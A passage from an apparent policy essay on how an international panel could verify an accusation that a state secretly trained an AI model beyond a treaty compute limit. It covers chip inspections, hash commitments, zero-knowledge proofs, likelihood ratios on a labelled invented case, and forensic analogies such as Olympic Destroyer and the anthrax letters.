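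Lower limits are much harder to enforce. By the same formula, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 7,600 inspections a year in a state with 100,000 chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could monitor ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors.

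The account would cover only the chips in the system. Shavit notes that the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that some chips would need an exemption because they do other scientific work. The state could also have rented chips abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for, and a state would need only 3,200 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at the speed assumed in the previous section.

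Nobody had put such a system into operation by late 2026. Without one, the accused state would have to rely on job logs, electricity bills and purchase records, most of which it controls. A specific accusation is easier to answer. The note in the scenario names one data centre and one season, and the state may be able to show that the data centre's chips were busy with other customers' work throughout that season. That would disprove the note's account but leave open whether the run took place somewhere else.

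### Records the state must create in advance

Much of this evidence is convincing only if the state committed to it before knowing what the accusation would be. The easiest commitment to make is a dated hash. A laboratory can combine the hashes of thousands of checkpoints into one short code by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. If the laboratory publishes that code, it can later prove that any one checkpoint was in the set without revealing the others.

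*SciCheck* (2026) describes a system for scientific models in which the trainer publishes a code after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments a checker will repeat, and the trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. This saves a lot of storage when training involves many epochs. But a large language model may be trained on most of its text only once, so its developer would need to publish codes more often. Otherwise, the developer could have to store a thousand checkpoints at once, which would take up about 2.4 petabytes for a model with 200 billion weights, including the optimizer state.

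A hash can show what the records contained on a certain day, but not that they were true. A state could also publish hashes of several inconsistent records and later reveal whichever suited it. The agreement should therefore require one numbered entry per run and give inspectors the right to open any entry.

A signed training claim is a statement of how a model was made, tied to the hash of the finished model file. Tan and colleagues propose making these claims with in-toto and Sigstore, existing tools for recording and signing how software was built. They have only outlined the design and have not yet tested its coverage or running costs. Signing a claim takes almost no effort, so its value as evidence depends on whether someone independent checked the statement before the state signed it.

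Liu and Sharma's system checks training as it happens. A program running alongside takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, signs it and links it to the previous one. It also repeats about 1 per cent of the steps to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded result. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system detected almost every substitution, addition or removal of data large enough to matter for a poisoning attack. It increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent for the sharded 2-billion-weight model.

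The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma hide the program's workings to make tampering and imitation difficult. That may be enough for a research leaderboard, their immediate purpose, but a treaty panel could not safely assume that it would stop an intelligence service.

Cankaya's design does not rely on software that the state controls. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic between a data centre's AI servers and the outside, and send only hashes of it to the verifier. The state would store the traffic or be able to reproduce it. Months later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the state to explain them, with each side's computers repeating the work in a sealed room. The state could answer questions about any period when the taps were in place, provided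 it had kept the data. Cankaya thinks that states would accept the system only if it cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets for a system that nobody has built yet, although most of its parts are on sale.

A hash can fail to match even if the state hasn't cheated. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and that the checking software can make mistakes. The parties would have to test the system for such faults and agree in advance how to investigate them. Otherwise, a guilty state could blame every mismatch on the equipment.

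Zero-knowledge proofs would, in principle, protect the state's secrets best. They let someone prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, using records from network taps and hashes that the trainer publishes during the run. If 1 per cent of the entries in a table were wrong, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the error about once in 10²⁰ tries.

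Their design also keeps a running total of the computation. The trainer commits to a maximum before starting, and each proof shows that the total is still below it. For a $100 million run, they estimate that the trainer would pay an additional $2 million to $10 million.

These figures are projections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres, so it could not verify a model like Kimi K3. They also write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation in training for a model with a million weights or more. That is hard to reconcile with zkDL, a system they cite, which according to Liu and Sharma takes less than a second per update for models with 10 million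 weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues may mean a proof of the rounded arithmetic that chips perform, because earlier systems first convert the calculation to a different kind of arithmetic.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the state declared. To rule out a secret one, the panel would still need to know that no large cluster was outside the system.

### When the file is not in the registry

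An agreement might require states to register a hash of every model above a certain size. If the leaked file's hash is in the registry, the panel knows which declared model it is and can go straight to the records. The panel can conclude much less from a missing hash.

The model's hash would be missing from the register if the state had trained the model in secret, as the accuser will argue. It would also be missing if a third party outside the agreement had trained the model, if the model was too old or too small to need registration, or if somebody had altered a registered file. For example, none of the copies of Miqu that users converted to another number format would have matched a registered hash, even if Mistral had registered the original.

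It is no better for the accused to argue instead that a file missing from its register cannot be its own, because the register contains only what the state chose to declare. Tan and colleagues propose quarantining such files, which is more sensible because it neither accepts nor rejects a file merely for lacking evidence of its origin.

If a registry also held information that survives small changes to a file, such as the 4,096 numbers per model that SELF compares, the panel could recognise a compressed or lightly tuned copy of a declared model. A model that the state never declared would still be missing from the registry.

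## Weighing the results and wording a finding

By this stage the panel has a pile of results, most of which fit more than one explanation. To weigh a result, it has to ask how much more probable that result is if the accusation is true than if something else happened. Statisticians express the answer as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result | one explanation) / P(result | another explanation)

Here P(result | X) is the probability of getting the result if X is true. The panel multiplies its earlier odds by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the result is equally probable under either explanation. Suppose the panel thought a true leak (A) was three-quarters as likely as a disguised public model (B), and then got a result 9.5 times as probable under A. The odds become 0.75 × 9.5, so A is now about seven times as likely as B.

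The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) recommends this method for all types of forensic evidence in a guideline that dates from 2015. In the guideline's example of how laboratories can put ratios into words, 2 to 10 is "weak support", 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong", with two grades above that. Analysts should write down the possible results and their probabilities before they run a test. They must also compare at least two explanations, and should not pick the rival that makes the ratio largest.

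A tiny p-value can accompany a likelihood ratio of about 1. For example, even a near-certain match between the leaked weights and a public model is about equally likely whether the accused state or a forger produced the weights, since either could have downloaded the model.

### A case with invented numbers

The probabilities below are invented. Before opening the file, the panel gives B the highest probability because relabelling takes little effort, and a third party's model (C) the lowest because training from scratch is so expensive. The panel then gets three results in turn: no match with a public model, a tokenizer that matches the accused's, and a compute estimate above the limit.

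| | A: true leak | B: disguised public model | C: third party's model | D: lawful or older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P(no public match) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Updated probability | 47% | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| P(tokenizer matches) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Updated probability | 48% | 4% | 14% | 34% |
| P(compute appears above limit) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
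| Updated probability | 74% | 2% | 12% | 12% |

For the first update, the panel multiplies each starting probability by the probability below it, which gives 0.285, 0.040, 0.095 and 0.190. These add up to 0.610, so the first updated probability is 0.285 divided by 0.610, or 47 per cent. The panel repeats the calculation for each new result, using probabilities that assume the earlier results. Under B, for example, the tokenizer figure should describe public models that the comparison of weights did not detect.

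The tokenizer match moves A by only one percentage point, because a forger would copy the accused's tokenizer on purpose and a lawful model from the accused would have it anyway. The compute estimate moves A far more because, on these numbers, a lawful run would rarely appear to be over the limit.

The three results together are 51 times as probable under A as under B, which is moderate support on ENFSI's scale. They are only 4.3 times as probable under A as under D, and twice as probable under A as under C. An accuser could truthfully quote the ratio of 51 and leave out the other two ratios. The 74 per cent also depends heavily on the panel's initial view that a third party was unlikely.

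The table's answer depends on the claim. The accused trained the model if either A or D is true, and these have a combined probability of 86 per cent. The training broke the rule if A is true, and perhaps if C is, and these also have a combined probability of 86 per cent. The whole accusation is true only if A is.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the invented case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
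| None | 74% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 | 36% | 3% | 36% | 25% |
| Starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 | 90% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Unreliable compute estimate: 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.50 | 55% | 3% | 14% | 28% |
| The model under D is a large one from before the agreement, so its compute figure is 0.90 | 53% | 1% | 9% | 37% |

Two governments with the same evidence could reach different conclusions. One that suspects a hostile intelligence service might start from the second row and find the accused and a third party equally likely to be responsible, while one that has distrusted the accused for years might start from the third and be 90 per cent sure that the accused is responsible. There is no record of past cases to settle which starting point is right.

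ENFSI advises experts to tell the court how probable the findings are under each explanation, and to leave the probability of the explanations to the judge. A panel could do the same by publishing the three rows of test probabilities, with its reasons for each, so that any government can combine them with its own starting probabilities for the explanations.

The last two rows matter more because they concern the panel's own work. Estimates of training compute from weights are rough, so the figures 0.90 and 0.20 may be more precise than the method justifies. The 0.20 also assumes that D is a small permitted run. A stolen copy of a large model from before the agreement would appear over the limit as often as a real violation. ENFSI advises analysts to vary their probabilities in this way. If a plausible change takes A from 74 to 53 per cent, the panel should report both numbers.

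### Traces that come together

Suppose the accuser's dossier lists five traces: the product name, the writing style, the refusals, favourite phrases and habits of reasoning. Each is three times as likely if the accused trained the model as if a third party did. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, or moderately strong support. But if a forger trains a model on the output of the accused's chatbot, that model may reproduce all five traces at once. Once the panel has found one trace, it can expect the other four under either explanation, so the combined ratio is still close to 3.

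Evidence from outside the file can have the same fault. If the satellite pictures, the electricity figures and the informant all come from the accuser's intelligence service, the panel has only one source, whose honesty it needs to check.

### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a destructive computer virus, later named Olympic Destroyer, attacked the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that one component had a "Rich header" identical to that of a program by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into most Windows programs, listing the tools used to build them. SecurityWeek reported that the pattern appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database.

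The header's rarity made coincidence very unlikely, but it did not help distinguish Lazarus from an imitator. Both would produce the header equally reliably, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is about 1.

A conflict between the header and the rest of the program exposed the forgery. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the code referred to a system file that did not exist when that version was current, and it began with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version and got a completely different header. It also found another copy of the virus, apparently compiled soon after the attack on the hotels, in which the attackers seem to have forgotten to fake the header.

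Kaspersky's accounts differ on how close its analysts came to a false accusation. *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the header and other similarities led them to conclude at first that Lazarus was responsible, until the motives and inconsistencies found on site made them look again. According to the technical report on the header, the match seemed "too good to be true" from the start.

A panel should compare the parts of a leak that are easy to rewrite, such as a training log, with those that are hard to change, such as the checkpoints the log describes.

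The comparison fails because Kaspersky could rebuild the program in minutes to see what a genuine header looked like, while nobody can retrain a 200-billion-weight model to see what its configuration file should contain. Looking for contradictions also helps little under C or D, where most or all of the material is authentic.

Exposing the fake did not identify the attacker either. Kaspersky called attribution "still an open question", though it noted that a Russian-speaking group had used some of the same services. A planted trace does not prove that the party it points to is innocent. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) notes that hackers may also use such traces to undermine confidence in investigators. An accused state could in principle release a clumsy forgery of its own model to discredit a genuine leak.

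### What science established about the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI traced the spores to a flask called RMR-1029 at an army laboratory in Maryland, and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial.

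The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to examine the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were "consistent with" the spores having come from the flask but did not definitively demonstrate it. It also found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish the spores' origin. The Justice Department had gone further, writing that the flask was "conclusively identified" as the parent material.

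The genetic evidence was a set of four mutations found in the letters. The FBI tested over a thousand laboratory samples of the same strain for these mutations, and 947 gave clear results for all four. If the mutations had occurred independently, the expected number of samples with all four would have been 0.0004, but the National Research Council notes that there were eight. The mutations were not independent because all the samples descended from one strain isolated in 1981, and laboratories had shared and mixed their stocks. Language models also have common ancestors and shared data, so a panel that multiplied the probabilities of their similarities as if they were independent could also underestimate how often those similarities occur together.

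Seven of the eight samples came from the army laboratory. But that laboratory had supplied 598 of the 947 samples, so at least seven of the eight would have come from it by chance about one time in seven. Similarly, a panel whose collection consists mostly of the accused state's models should expect its closest matches to come from that state.

A sample that Ivins submitted, supposedly from the flask, contained none of the four mutations. The Justice Department argued that a properly prepared sample could not have missed them all. When the FBI sampled the flask 30 more times, 16 samples tested positive for all four mutations and one tested positive for only one. None missed all four, so a complete miss was improbable, but the review still judged this evidence weaker than the department had stated. A panel that receives model weights from the accused likewise needs to know how often its test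 fails on an honest submission before it treats a mismatch as deception.

A later audit, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), criticised the FBI for leaving out measures of uncertainty and for not fully understanding how the mutations arise. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports that one of the tests had a 43 per cent false negative rate. A negative result from that test cuts the odds that the mutation is present by at most a factor of 2.3.

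In this case too, the evidence would have supported some of the four claims better than others. Scientists identified the strain correctly, and radiocarbon dating showed that the spores in one letter were produced after 1998. The scientists could not determine where the spores were made, and estimates of the time needed to make them ranged from two or three days to several months.

Unlike spores, weights do not mutate in storage and anyone can copy them exactly, so a match between two models can be far more certain than a match on four mutations. But the FBI could subpoena laboratories, seize the flask and interview thousands of witnesses, whereas the panel depends largely on the consent of states. The panel also can't assume that a leaked file wasn't planted to incriminate a state, while nobody appears to have planted the mutations to incriminate the army laboratory.

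### Grading each claim

International investigations of chemical weapons in Syria offer a model for keeping claims separate. OPCW (2024) explains that one team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons determines whether anyone used such weapons, and another collects evidence on who did. The second team reaches its conclusions on "reasonable grounds", which OPCW (2023) describes as the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes the organisation's head as saying that the team's evidence on the attack in Douma also "refuted all other alleged scenarios". The team can only establish facts, however, and OPCW (2026) says that it has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance.

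A weights panel could grade each claim as "not determined", "consistent with the evidence", "supported on reasonable grounds" or "established". For "reasonable grounds", it might require the results to be at least 100 times as probable if the claim is true as they would be under any explanation in which the claim is false. Given the starting probabilities in the invented case, a ratio of 100 against every rival explanation would give A a probability of 98 per cent. "Established" should require a much higher ratio and at least two kinds of outside evidence from unconnected sources.

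Running the weights is enough to establish the first claim, that the model is real. For the other claims, the grades might require the following.

| Claim | Consistent with the evidence | Supported on reasonable grounds | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training broke the rule | The range of compute estimates extends above the limit, and nothing dates the run to before the rule | The whole range is above the limit, or chip and power records show a large enough run; other evidence dates it after the rule | Training records that survive repeated segments, power readings for the whole run, and proof that no exemption applied |
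| The accused trained it | No public match, and no result that points clearly to somebody else | An employee whose job, access and story the panel has checked, or a match with a private model once theft and a common ancestor are unlikely | Both of these, plus purchases, contracts or payroll records that tie the accused to the run |
| It happened at the alleged place and time | The named data centre had suitable chips, and the model's knowledge fits the date | Delivery records put enough chips there in time, and meter readings show a matching load | Job logs from those machines that lead to the leaked checkpoint, confirmed by staff |

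Power readings can show only that the chips were busy, since a permitted run would draw the same power as a prohibited one. The panel also needs readings from the hall that housed the chips, because nobody outside a large data centre would notice the load. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 1,600 H100s for 90 days. If each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs only a little over 2 megawatts in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts.

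With the file and the three results in the invented case, but no outside evidence, a fair finding might read:

1. The file contains a working language model with broad abilities. Established.
2. The evidence is consistent with a run above the limit. It is also consistent with a smaller run, and with a large run from before the agreement.
3. The evidence is consistent with training by the accused. It is also consistent with training by a third party that copied the accused's tokenizer.
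4. The panel has not determined where or when the training took place.

The second sentence in items 2 and 3 is essential because it names the rival explanation, which makes the finding much harder to overstate. The Justice Department turned "consistent with" into "conclusively identified", and an accuser will be tempted to do the same.

### The cost of each mistake

Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent state and M the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm when the probability of guilt exceeds

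F / (F + M)

If sanctions on an innocent state would be four times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the invented case, at 74 per cent, falls short. If disrupting the wrong project by force would be 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 95 per cent. An inspection that did a tenth as much harm as a missed violation would be justified above 9 per cent, so even the government that put A at 36 per cent should want one. Members who disagree about the accused's guilt may therefore still agree on an inspection.

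Inspections can do harm, though, by exposing secrets. If an unnecessary inspection did half as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent.

Science cannot determine F and M, so the members of an AI agreement would have to set them by political judgement, preferably before they know which state is accused. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismologist, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

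Besides bringing sanctions on an innocent state, a false finding rewards the forger and, under explanation C, lets the actual violator escape. A missed violation leaves the guilty state with a powerful model and may persuade other members that they can ignore the limit. The decision is more urgent if the project is still running. Daley points out that detecting a run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning. If the leaked checkpoint comes from a finished run, the members lose little by waiting two months for better evidence. If it comes from the middle of a run, two months may be enough to finish the model, which strengthens the case for an immediate inspection.

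If the panel cannot support the accusation, it should say that the evidence was insufficient and avoid wording that clears the accused. It should also keep the original file and every comparison model, because better tests on weights could change the finding years later. The National Research Council likewise urged investigators to preserve the anthrax samples because newer sequencing methods might strengthen or weaken the link to the flask.
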